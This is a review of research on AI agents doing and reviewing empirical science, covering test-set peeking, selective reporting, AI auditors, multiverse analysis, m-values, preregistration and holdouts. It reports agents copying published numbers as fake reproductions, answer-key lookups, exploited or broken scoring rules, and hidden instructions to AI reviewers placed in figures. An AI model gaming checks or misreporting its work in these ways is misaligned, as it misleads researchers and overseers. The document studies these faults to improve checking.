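To find out whether the test results affected the choice, Luo and colleagues took sets of five versions that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test results, so that the best version in training and validation now had the worst test result. A system that chose properly would ignore the change. Each figure below comes from 200 trials:

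| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, original results | Agent Laboratory, test results reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original results | The AI Scientist v2, test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Picking the version with the best test score inflates the reported score, even when every number is real. Suppose five versions would each be right 70% of the time on new examples. On a test set of 1,000 examples, chance moves each score up or down by about 1.4 percentage points. If these movements are independent, the best of the five will score about 71.7% on average, and the best of 50 about 73.3%. The real inflation would be smaller, because scores on the same test set partly move together. But a gain of one or two points is often enough for a machine-learning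 paper to report an improvement.

The reversed results are an extreme case, and the experiment does not measure how much the systems' published scores were inflated. Both systems date from 2025, but a better language model would not necessarily remove the fault, because it lies in how the developers arranged the work. Hiding the test results until the system has made its choice would remove the fault.

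### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues next tested whether a reviewer could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right half the time. They gave the projects to an auditor running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it which fault to look for and how to recognise it.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
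| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance (51%). This may be partly because of how Luo and colleagues made the test. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so they planted them by hand. For peeking, they changed the code and the logs, which may have left nothing in the paper to find. The result is therefore a poor estimate of what reviewers miss in general, though it fairly illustrates what happens when the evidence isn't in the paper.

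Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, found a similar problem in 117 computer-science papers that agents wrote for about $9 each. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Rejected human submissions to the ICLR conference averaged 5.34, and accepted ones averaged 5.59. When other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points. Because the reviewers were different too, access to the code and logs may not explain the whole drop.

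The researchers' own inspection is more informative. They found that 31% of Claude Code's papers contradicted the code or results, compared with only 5% of Codex's. Yet the reviewer that read only manuscripts had given Codex the lower average score, 4.93. It rewarded Claude Code's papers for being more ambitious than Codex's modest ones, and without the files it could not see that they matched the underlying work less often.

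### Referees that read and referees that run code

The 936 agents in Ahmad and colleagues' research community set up their own journal in the project's last week. Maier reports that the journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation, so their objections gave the editor little help in deciding which drafts to reject. The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Sixteen drafts is a small sample, but the two rates would have to be much further apart for the objections to be useful.

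Reading the code worked better. During a pause in refereeing, the editor read the code behind three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key. In another project, the instructions gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. A third program replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew it. Without the leak, the program's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Elsewhere in the project, agents had recomputed headline results from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. Recomputing the results would not have caught this leak, because the program really had produced the 91.7%.

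A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. For instance, if a referee objects that one unusual group of cases drives a result, a script can remove that group and repeat the analysis. These tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major (49%) and 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%).

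The referees could therefore tell roughly which problems mattered, but an editor who accepted every major criticism would have been wrong about half the time. Running a script doesn't always show whether a criticism is right either. If the script replaces one defensible analytical choice with another and the conclusion changes, the finding is not robust, but the original analysis may still be the better one.

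### Checkers that know the expected answer

Running code does not protect against faults if the checker copies the answer. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, using 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Some of these researchers also ran the immigration experiment on Claude Code and Codex.

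An agent received a paper's data and code, without the title or the authors' names, and had to report particular results, such as one coefficient in a table. The researchers had run the code by hand three times and kept only results that matched the paper each time, so a wrong answer was the agent's fault and not the original authors'. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex got 62.1%, partly because Codex often failed to get old code running. Claude Code could fully identify only 11% of the papers from their files, so it was probably not remembering the answers.

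Ten of the tasks lacked some of the necessary data, so the correct answer was "No Data". For example, one study measured cheating on surveys in Germany and the United States but shared only the German data. An agent asked for the American rate should reply that it can't be calculated.

The researchers repeated the tests with the published paper among the files. In a further version, they also told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to those in the paper. The table shows how often the agents correctly reported that data were missing:

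| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the paper | 63% | 90% |
| Data, code, the paper and a request to match it | 70% | 60% |

When the agents failed, they tended to copy the number from the paper and present it as a reproduction. Giving Claude Code the paper was enough to cause this, and asking it to match the paper made no clear difference. For Codex, most of the decline came with that request. Each percentage is based on only 30 answers, from ten tasks run three times each, so the gap between 63% and 70% is two answers.

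When Codex was given the paper and asked to match it, its accuracy on all 221 tasks rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, mainly because it gave up less often. But these instructions also made it worst at noticing missing data, and a journal that judged its checker by overall accuracy would choose them.

A simple precaution is to have one agent run the code without seeing the paper, then have an ordinary program compare its results with the published ones. The agent would lose some help in understanding badly organised files, but for Claude Code that help made a difference of only about one percentage point.

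### When the discarded analyses are gone

Luo and colleagues' auditor was much better at detecting selective reporting when it had the logs and code. With the paper alone, it flagged 32% of the projects that had this fault and 25% of those that did not, so a flag was almost no evidence of the fault. With the logs and code, it flagged 67% of the projects with the fault and 27% of those without it. The logs helped because they contained the unsuccessful experiments. If the systems had saved only the successful experiment, the files would have given an auditor little more evidence than the paper did.

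The reviewers in Miao and colleagues' experiment were in that position when they passed most of the analyses that agents had picked from 100. More reviewing doesn't solve this. In Gao and Xiao's market study, AI review did little to narrow the spread of estimates, because a reviewer can improve an analysis without showing what the alternatives would have given.

Reviewers can miss selection even when they have a complete log. A user could start 20 agents on the same question and submit only the best result, with its full log. Every step in that log would be genuine, but reviewers would not see the other 19 runs.

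*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the usual paper with a package that keeps failed experiments and rejected hypotheses alongside the code and raw results. The package is mainly meant to help other agents build on the work. In tests on five research tasks, records of earlier failures sped up progress but could also keep a capable agent from trying something different. A reviewer would need these records even when they hinder later agents, because they show how many chances the original agent had to find a good result.

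### Blind spots that reviewers share

Asking several AI reviewers is cheap, but it helps only if they miss different things. Let b be the share of faults that no reviewer running on a particular model can see, and let m be the chance that one such reviewer misses any other fault. If they miss those other faults independently, the share that n reviewers all miss is

b + (1 − b)mⁿ

Suppose a single reviewer misses 40% of faults. If reviewers share no blind spot, b is 0 and m is 0.4, so three reviewers together miss only 6.4%. If a quarter of faults are invisible to the model, b is 0.25 and m is 0.2. One reviewer still misses 40%, but three together miss 25.6%, and adding more reviewers can't bring the figure below 25%.

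Nobody has measured b well, but there are signs that it isn't zero. Maier reports that, in the agent community, agents running on the same families of models shared blind spots. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes a team in a protein-design competition that gave an agent the separate role of reviewer. This helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

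Human peer review may also be getting less varied. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) examines how often reviews of the same paper repeat each other's criticisms, and reports that reviews have become more alike since language models came into use. The comparison doesn't establish that AI caused the change, and software that detects AI writing makes mistakes. But an editor may take three similar reviews for independent opinions when the same model helped write them all.

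Models from different companies should be less likely to miss the same faults. MoltJournal, an experimental journal for agents that Torres also describes, draws its panels from different families of models where possible. Skepthical combines models from three companies and found 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics, compared with 61% for the best single model using the detailed instructions. But GPT-5.5 alone found 69% with a shorter version of those instructions, so the evidence that mixing models helps is weak. Two good models can also disagree, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did when they graded the same papers, and someone then has to find out which is right.

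Some blind spots come from missing information rather than from the model. If none of the reviewers receives the discarded analyses, b is close to 1 for selective reporting, no matter which companies' models the reviewers run on.

Authors can also exploit a shared weakness. Torres mentions cases of people hiding instructions to AI reviewers inside published figures. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy, whereas an author would have to fool each human referee separately.

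### What would show that checking keeps pace

Price no longer limits the use of AI reviews. At the agent journal's rate, it would cost about $2 in total to review once each of the 53 papers and proposals that Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced. But referees at that price read only the text, and someone must still decide which of their objections are right.

That work grows with the number of papers. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a week and 100 of them have a serious fault. An auditor as accurate as Luo and colleagues', given logs and code, would flag 78 of the faulty papers and 270 of the 900 sound ones. If a person needs two hours to check each flag, checking them all would take about 700 hours a week, or 17 people working full time, and the auditor would still miss 22 faulty papers. If it wrongly flagged only 3% of the sound papers, checking would take about 210 hours.

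Checking can therefore keep up if auditors raise fewer false alarms, or if programs settle more of the objections without a person, as the guest editor's scripts did. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of the same name that takes the second approach. For every paper the system writes, Google reruns the code to confirm the reported numbers, looks for violations of the task's rules, compares the described method with the program and verifies that each reference exists. None of the 1,814 references was invented.

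Checks like these can grow as fast as the output. But the developer ran them on its own system, and confirming a number does not show how many versions the system tried before reporting it.

MoltJournal requires agents to earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate, so more submissions require more reviews. This rule doesn't guarantee that the reviews find a paper's faults.

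Journals could measure how often reviewers find faults by adding papers with known faults to the normal queue without telling the reviewers. The faults should include errors in the text, errors in the code and results picked from many discarded runs. With about 250 examples of each kind, a journal could estimate the share it catches to within five percentage points. It would also need to record false alarms, the hours people spend resolving them and the number of papers still waiting.

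If these figures held steady while submissions grew tenfold, that would be good evidence that reviewers were keeping up. A growing queue would be an obvious warning, but a fall in the share of faults caught would be harder to notice if the queue stayed stable. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, so the journal would have to compare its results with later corrections and failed replications, which can take years to appear.

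## Measuring how much a finding depends on analytical choices

A multiverse analysis runs many or all of the defensible specifications, showing results that a single reported analysis leaves out. Researchers have known about the method for years but seldom used it because it takes so much work. In two recent projects, agents did that work for about $100 or less per question or paper.

### From one result to a curve

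Suppose a study of vitamin D could measure depression in three defensible ways, adjust for any of four sets of variables, and include either all adults or only those over 50. These choices give 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 specifications, and a multiverse analysis runs them all. Sara Steegen, Andrew Gelman and two colleagues described the method under this name in 2016.

A specification curve, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson set out in 2020, displays the results. The researcher sorts the 24 estimates from lowest to highest and plots each with its margin of error. A grid underneath shows the choices behind each estimate. If the whole curve lies on one side of zero, the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the choices included. If the curve crosses zero, the grid may show why. For example, every positive estimate might come from an analysis that left out body weight.

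To do this by hand, someone has to think of the alternatives, decide which are defensible and write code for each. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) found that the median paper they examined involved 26 choices, with 215 options in total. With only two options each, 26 choices would give 67 million specifications, so people also have to decide which specifications to leave out. In an earlier project they cite, teams took an average of 13 working days to reproduce an article and check its robustness, even with the original data and code.

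Adding specifications doesn't always make the analysis more informative. If a study has to adjust for age, 500 versions without that adjustment don't show whether the finding is fragile. Critics have warned that a multiverse full of unjustified alternatives can become a "black hole", as Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) recount in *ForkSCOPE*. Simonsohn and his colleagues therefore include a specification only if it tests the same claim, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another.

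### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a single number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the defensible ones. Let t₀ be the reported result, such as a z-statistic, and let T be the result of a specification drawn at random from a stated distribution of defensible specifications. Then

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares: the share of specifications with a result at least as low as the reported one, and the share with a result at least as high. If 20 of 1,000 specifications give a result at least as high as the reported one, the smaller share is 0.02 and the m-value is 0.04. A result in the middle of the distribution has an m-value close to 1. The doubling allows for results that are extreme in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided p-value.

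An m-value measures how often other defensible analyses of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, whereas a p-value keeps the analysis fixed and measures how often chance would produce such a result if there were no effect. The m-value involves no null hypothesis, so a small one is not evidence that an effect exists. A result with p = 0.001 and m = 0.02 would be surprising if there were no effect and the paper's analysis were the right one, but few other defensible analyses of the same data give a result that extreme.

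If researchers picked their specifications at random from the distribution, 5% of them would still get an m-value below 0.05, so one small m-value is weak evidence that someone searched for a result. But random picking is unlikely to produce a large excess of small values across many reports.

### Sampling the analyses that agents try

Calculating an m-value requires a large set of defensible specifications. Miao and colleagues collect one with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data, while this one redraws the analysis. For the question of whether immigration affects support for welfare, it worked as follows:

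1. A language model wrote three personas, one opposed to immigration, one in favour and one neutral.
2. The researchers gave each persona to 20 agents, which worked in ten rounds as in the experiment on beliefs. Software logged every specification they tried, about 6,000 in all.
3. The same correction and AI review as in that experiment left 4,392.
4. The researchers compared each reported result with these 4,392 and calculated its m-value.

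The opposing personas are there on purpose, because they lead agents into parts of the analysis space that a neutral agent might never try.

The 60 runs cost about $100, and anyone can reuse them to assess another claim about the same question and data. The estimate was negative in 71% of the specifications. The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, or from a highly significant negative effect to a clearly significant positive one. The middle 95% of the effect sizes spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. For this question, the choice of analysis therefore creates much more uncertainty than the sampling error that papers normally report.

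Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05 and 1.8% had m-values below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected if analyses were chosen at random. Among statistically significant results, 40% of those from human teams had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of those from agents. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting.

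The human teams had little reason to search for striking results, since they became co-authors whatever they found, and there are other explanations for the excess. The agents' analyses had gone through corrections to how they calculated uncertainty, while the human ones had not. A team that treated people in the same country as independent of one another would understate its uncertainty and get an extreme z-statistic from the first model it tried. With about 21 analyses per team, a few teams with unusual methods could also produce much of the excess. We can't tell from the 13.5% why the human results were more spread out than the agents'.

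A large m-value can mislead too. On the immigration question, results of z = −4 and z = 2.5 would both have m-values above 0.05, since both fall between −5.3 and 2.9. Both would be statistically significant, yet they contradict each other. A result can be typical of the defensible analyses even when those analyses disagree widely, so an m-value should always be reported with the whole curve.

### Listing the choices before running them

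Gao and Xiao found in a pilot that 150 independent agents mostly rediscovered the same analytical choices. They therefore designed a procedure in which one agent lists the choices, others decide which to use, and no agent checks its own work.

The procedure starts from a published paper with its data and code. An agent first reproduces the main estimate to check that the agents have understood the analysis before they vary it. Another agent then lists every analytical choice it can find and all the plausible options for each, including doubtful ones. For the ten papers in the study, the lists contained between 138 and 266 options.

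A separate agent grades each option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option must estimate the quantity the paper's claim is about, suit the study's design and not duplicate another option. Of 1,857 options, the agent graded 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. It then selects the four to eight choices likely to matter most, combines their options into a grid of about 100 to 250 specifications, and decides how to calculate the p-values. It does all of this before any alternative estimate exists, so it can't pick options for the results they give.

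The next agent writes a program to run the grid, and another compares the program with the plan. Across the ten papers, these reviews found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, which would have produced plausible but meaningless p-values. The agents had to fix each error or rebut the criticism in writing before anyone used the results. Finally, an agent looks up what the paper says about the choices that turned out to matter. The whole procedure cost $28 to $96 per paper and took two to five hours of agents' working time.

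Gao and Xiao report the share of specifications that keep the published direction, and the share that keep both the direction and a p-value below 0.05. In nine of the ten papers, most specifications kept the direction of the main effect. In only two did more than half also keep it significant. Two papers at opposite ends show what lies behind such figures:

| | Paper A | Paper E |
|---|---|---|
| What the paper studied | A policy that began on a single date | A change that reached different groups at different times |
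| Specifications counted | 216 | 108 |
| Kept the published direction | 100% | 22% |
| Kept the direction and were significant | 30% | 0% |
| Choice that mattered most | Which variables to adjust for | Which groups to use for comparison |

Paper A held up well. All of its specifications gave a positive effect, although fewer than a third were significant. An ordinary robustness section with five or six alternatives could not have shown that the direction was so consistent. But the paper adjusted for variables measured after the policy began, which the policy might have changed. Without those adjustments, the median estimate was about half the published one. Significance also depended on how the outcome was defined. With the published definition, 58% of the distinct specifications were significant, compared with 2% under an alternative.

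Paper E compared groups that had just experienced the change with groups that had experienced it earlier. This can distort the estimate, because the earlier groups may still be responding to the change. The published effect came entirely from these comparisons. When the agents removed them, most estimates pointed the other way, but only one was statistically significant. The data therefore don't support the published claim or establish the opposite.

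Five of the ten papers contained a specific claim of robustness that their own data did not support. One of these claims was that a more cautious way of calculating uncertainty did not change the results, but when the agents used it, every main result lost statistical significance. Because the papers are anonymous, outsiders can't check these assessments. The ten papers came from one journal and were not a random sample.

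### The same method on 324 papers

In their larger study, Gao and Xiao applied a similar procedure to 324 papers in finance and accounting. Each paper relied on one of 13 natural experiments, which are events, such as a change in stock-market rules, that affect some companies and not others. The agents estimated 62,409 specifications.

On average, 68% of a paper's specifications found an effect in the published direction, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. For 23% of the claims, no specification met both criteria. Claims that were statistically stronger when published held up better, as did those whose data or code the agents could find online.

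Some of the apparent fragility may come from the agents' failure to recreate the original studies, so the 25% should not be read as the share of finance research that is true. The agents had to rebuild the data for most of the papers, and for 77 of them they substituted other data for at least one source. They reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Among the claims they could reproduce, an average of 41% of specifications agreed with the paper, compared with 14% for the rest.

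The reproduced papers better show how results weaken as analytical choices change. When the agents kept a paper's own specification but used their preferred method for calculating uncertainty, 81% of the claims held. On average, 64% of specifications supported the claim when the agents changed one choice, and 47% did when they changed three or more. In 16% of all papers with a directional claim, a single choice decided the result, meaning that the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another. A referee could ask for a justification of that choice.

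### Choices that nobody listed

Both methods can vary only the choices that a person or an agent has identified. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice, and Gao and Xiao rely on an agent's list. In September 2026, Balaji and colleagues published ForkSCOPE, which is designed to find choices without starting from a list.

ForkSCOPE works from finished analyses. A language model divides each program into passages that involve a decision and passages that do not, such as those that load a file. It then groups passages that do the same thing in different words. The model classifies two groups as rival options for one choice if, by its assessment, a competent analyst could not sensibly do both in the same program. People review the doubtful cases and can trace every option back to the code.

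Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 223 analyses of the football data on red cards, 204 by agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiment and 19 by human teams. It found 317 choices with 777 options. Most of the choices either arose in few analyses or were made the same way in nearly all of them, but 17 were both common and contested. One of these was how to handle players with no skin-tone rating.

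Bertran and colleagues had compared the runs using their own list of 11 choices. ForkSCOPE recovered at least ten of these, but 60% of the choices it found most often were not on the list. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions in the code were missing from the written reports, though this figure roughly doubled when a different language model did the reading.

The total of 317 is approximate. On identical input, repeated runs found between 281 and 317 choices, and human raters thought some of the choices combined two separate decisions. The common choices were much more stable. When the researchers repeated the process from scratch, all 40 choices that had come up in more than ten analyses appeared again. The project, which cost $804, covered one dataset and used agents that all ran on the same model, so other questions may have more or fewer hidden choices.

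Leaving an analytical choice off the list can change the verdict on a paper. Gao and Xiao had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a second company, repeat their procedure on all ten papers. For one paper, the model's list of choices left out an adjustment for time trends that the original agents had applied in every specification. The share of specifications supporting the paper was 46% without the adjustment and 10% with it. Combining lists from several companies' models would catch some of these omissions.

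Agents may also overlook methods that people commonly use. In Huang and colleagues' finance experiment, agents rarely used daily data, though human teams often did. A set of specifications built by such agents would make a human team's result look extreme simply because the team used daily data. Miao and colleagues found that 80% of the human analyses of immigration used a type of statistical model that the agents had also used. For the other 20%, a small m-value may mean only that the agents never tried the team's method. The 80% figure is itself a generous measure of overlap, because analyses that use the same type of model can differ in everything else.

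### How the choice of distribution changes the answer

An m-value also depends on how often each kind of specification appears in the set. In the immigration data, for example, it matters how many specifications count existing immigrants and how many count new arrivals. Suppose a paper reports a positive effect, and that 1% of the first kind and 10% of the second give a result at least as high. If 90% of the specifications are of the first kind, the share in the tail is

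0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019

and m is 0.038. If the two kinds are equally common, the share is 0.055 and m is 0.11. The paper and the data are the same in both cases, but m is below 0.05 in only one of them.

No statistical rule determines the right mix of analytical options. Agentic Bootstrap weights each option by how often the agents try it, so their habits count as evidence. Gao and Xiao's grid gives every combination equal weight, so an option that few specialists would choose can count as much as the standard one. Whoever builds the set of specifications could also bias it, for example by including many extreme ones to make a reported result look ordinary. Having a journal build the set would be safer than leaving it to the author whose claim is under review.

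Miao and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the agent by rebuilding the set with Codex in place of Claude Code. The order of the human analyses was very similar in the two sets, with a correlation of 0.93, and 93% of the analyses fell on the same side of the m = 0.05 threshold in both. The other 7% is about 63 analyses, which is a lot when only about 121 were below 0.05 in the original set. Both sets used the same instructions, so the test could not show how a different list of choices would have changed the results.

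The number of specifications makes the m-value look more precise than it is. With 4,392 independent specifications, an m-value of 0.04 would have a standard error of about 0.004. But each agent produced 100 specifications in sequence and used its earlier results to choose the later ones, so many of them are similar. If each of the 60 runs provided only as much information as one independent specification, the standard error would be about 0.036, nearly as large as the m-value itself. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two figures. Miao and colleagues allow for the similarity by resampling whole runs when they calculate margins of error. This makes the margins more realistic, but the m-value itself still gives twenty nearly identical analyses the same weight as twenty different ones.

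A rare specification may also be the best one. The comparison that undermined Paper E was common before statisticians developed better methods. A researcher who adopted a better method early could have been right and still got an unusual result with a very small m-value. The m-value measures how far a result is from what other analysts would probably have found, so it can't show when most of them would have been wrong.

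Gao and Xiao's procedure deals with this by judging whether each option is valid, but the result then depends on the judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the procedure, it gave the same rating to 66% of the options that appeared on both lists and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For three of the other four, the models disagreed about how to calculate the p-values. In one of these three, no specification was significant with the original agents' preferred test, but 38% were with GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gao and Xiao note that the two tests answer different questions, so a specialist would have to decide which one suits the study.

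### What a reader can conclude

Counting significant specifications can make a sound result look fragile. Suppose a paper reports p = 0.04, and a defensible change to the analysis widens the margin of error by 10% without changing the estimate. The p-value rises to 0.06, so the specification no longer counts as significant. In a small study of a real effect, this could happen in most specifications. The typical size of the estimate and the share of specifications that keep the same direction are therefore more informative than the share that stay significant.

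Gao and Xiao warn that no study's result is likely to hold in every defensible specification, and that if referees expect it to, authors may report only the checks that pass. Robustness checks that are easy to run could also change what researchers choose to study. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) predicts that fragile findings will be harder to pass off as robust and that papers will become "safer". It says the consequences will depend on whether journals still value intellectual risk.

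Read with these limits in mind, the measures support fairly specific conclusions:

| Result | What a reader can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The specification curve crosses zero | Someone could defend the opposite direction with the same data | Which specifications are best |
| The m-value is small | Few analyses in the set give such an extreme result | Whether the cause is selective reporting, an unusual method or better judgement |
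| The m-value is large | The result is ordinary for that set | Whether the analyses in the set agree with one another |
| Most specifications keep the direction and significance | The conclusion doesn't depend much on the choices tested | Whether all the specifications share a bias |
| Few specifications stay significant | The evidence depends on particular choices or is too imprecise | Whether the effect is real |

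A bias shared across specifications is easy to miss because it makes their results agree. In one of the ten papers, 47% of the specifications found a significant effect in the published direction, the third-highest share for a main finding. The agents then tested whether the supposed effect was already present before the action meant to cause it, and found that it was in 90 of the 91 specifications that had supported the paper.

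## Records, advance plans and attempts at refutation

An m-value can show that a result is unusual, but not how the researcher came to report it. Other safeguards apply before or while an agent works. Researchers can record everything the agent does, fix the analysis in advance, withhold some data from it, or test whether its conclusion can be refuted. Most of these ideas are older than AI agents, which make them easier to use but also easier to get around.

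### Keeping the full record

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) describes a simple way to record an agent's search. The agent's task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one better forecast. It could edit only one program. A second program, which it was not allowed to change, scored each attempt, and a log listed every attempt with its score, including those that crashed or were discarded by the agent. Shin also saved every version of the edited program, so anyone can recompute the scores. Three runs produced 661 attempts.

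Shin told the agent to improve one particular forecasting method and not to combine it with others, but also to try more radical approaches if progress stalled. As improvements became harder to find, all three runs moved beyond the original method. This shift would not have been apparent from the final programs alone, but a reader can see in the log when it happened and decide whether the result still answers the original question.

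The record should also include the user's prompts. In Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration experiment, asking Claude Code to favour the hypothesis was enough to change its usual verdict. Someone who saw only the code would not know about that request.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research that AI systems do on their own, because their auditor found far more faults when it had both. Logs are easy to store but take time to read. An agent could also leave things out of a log that it writes itself, so separate software should do the recording. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system in which a program that the agents can't edit records the log. Even then, a user can run 20 agents and submit the complete log of only one.

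### Registering the plan first

Registration means publishing a dated hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting or seeing the data. This addresses the forking paths that don't show up in a log. As long as the analyst follows the plan, the data can't influence the choice of test, so the p-value keeps its usual meaning.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reviews early evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. Registration could cause this by reducing selective reporting, but researchers who register their studies may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

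Vaccaro writes mainly about experiments in which AI agents are the participants, but much of the argument also applies to agents that analyse data. One simulation tested whether language models' estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, as people's often do. The effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which used different models, wordings and rules for outliers.

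The economist John Horton and his colleagues doubt that registration is useful here. When an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try.

A registry that only stores plans would not be enough. Suppose a researcher registers 20 plans for testing hypotheses that are all false, has agents run the tests and publishes the only result with a small p-value. The researcher can truthfully write that the plan came first, but 20 independent tests were likely to produce at least one false positive.

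Readers therefore need to know how many plans there were. With 20 plans, they could require a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less even if the tests overlap. A registry could help by listing all the runs on the same question and dataset together and requiring a result for each, including abandoned ones. Vaccaro's proposed template does part of this by requiring researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and, if they register a comparison of several models, to report the results for all of them.

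When data already exist, a registration date doesn't prove that nobody analyzed them before registering a plan. A user could run 50 agents, register the analysis with the most convenient result and then run it again. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to confirm that they have not begun collecting data, but a researcher can lie.

An organisation that controls access to a dataset could instead release it only after receiving the plan. Agents can write their code without seeing the data, as one did from a description in the finance experiment by Huang, Menkveld and Yu. Withholding the data wouldn't work for public datasets such as NHANES, which anyone may already have downloaded, but researchers could register a plan for the survey's next round.

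A registered plan can still be flawed, and researchers may notice a mistake only after they see the data. Vaccaro would let them depart from the plan if they disclose the change and explain why they made it. A plan can also include rules for changing the method, such as using harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

### Holding back data

Researchers can let an agent search freely in one part of the data and then test its final result on the rest, called a holdout. After his agents had finished, Shin collected data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each final program on them once. The table compares the typical size of the forecast errors with that of a simple average of the 23 forecasts:

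| | Data used in the search | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 14% smaller | 5% smaller |
| Run 2 | 49% smaller | 19% smaller |
| Run 3 | 19% smaller | 9% larger |

Run 3 had looked better than Run 1 during the search, so a paper based only on the search data could have recommended a method worse than a simple average. The later data cover only 36 quarters, and even Run 2's advantage in them could be due to chance. Shin also cautions that a language model may have learned during training what happened in some of those years.

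A holdout loses its value if an analyst keeps consulting it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by simulating 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random characteristics and a label assigned by a simulated coin toss. The analyst looked for characteristics that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a predictor. It was right for over 63% of the holdout records, though no predictor could be expected to do better than 50% on new records.

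Their solution, the reusable holdout, puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout. For each predictor the analyst submits, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the predictor's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, it returns the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
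4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. Suppose a predictor is right 71% of the time on the training data and 70% on the holdout. The program will probably return 71%, and the analyst learns only that the result held up. If the holdout accuracy is 58%, the program returns about 58% and uses up part of the budget. The noise hides the influence of any single record, so the analyst can't gradually fit the predictor to the holdout's quirks.

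With Thresholdout, the analyst in the simulation no longer got a misleading 63%. When 20 of the characteristics really were related to the label, the analyst still found a good predictor. But these simulations used looser settings than the mathematical guarantee requires. With the constants in the proof, an analyst would need about 1.4 million holdout records to be 95% sure that 100 answers are all within ten percentage points of the truth, even with a budget of one.

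Accuracy is much easier to guarantee when the agent gets less information. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told agents only whether each new model beat the best one so far. With 5,000 holdout records, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there is a 95% chance that the measured accuracy of every successive best model is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy. On eight datasets, the agents did at least as well with these yes-or-no answers as with exact scores. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that improve themselves, with an error budget that covers every possible sequence of decisions to accept or reject a change.

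These methods work only if the agent has no other access to the holdout data. Bertran, Roth and Wu gave agents direct access to the data used for scoring and told them to maximise the score regardless of the consequences. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on that data was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data.

The scoring rule also has to be sound. Ganesan kept some data hidden from all agents, but on four occasions agents still exploited lenient scoring rules, usually within a single round. In another run, an agent wrote a scoring rule that rewarded worse results, and none of the system's checks detected the error.

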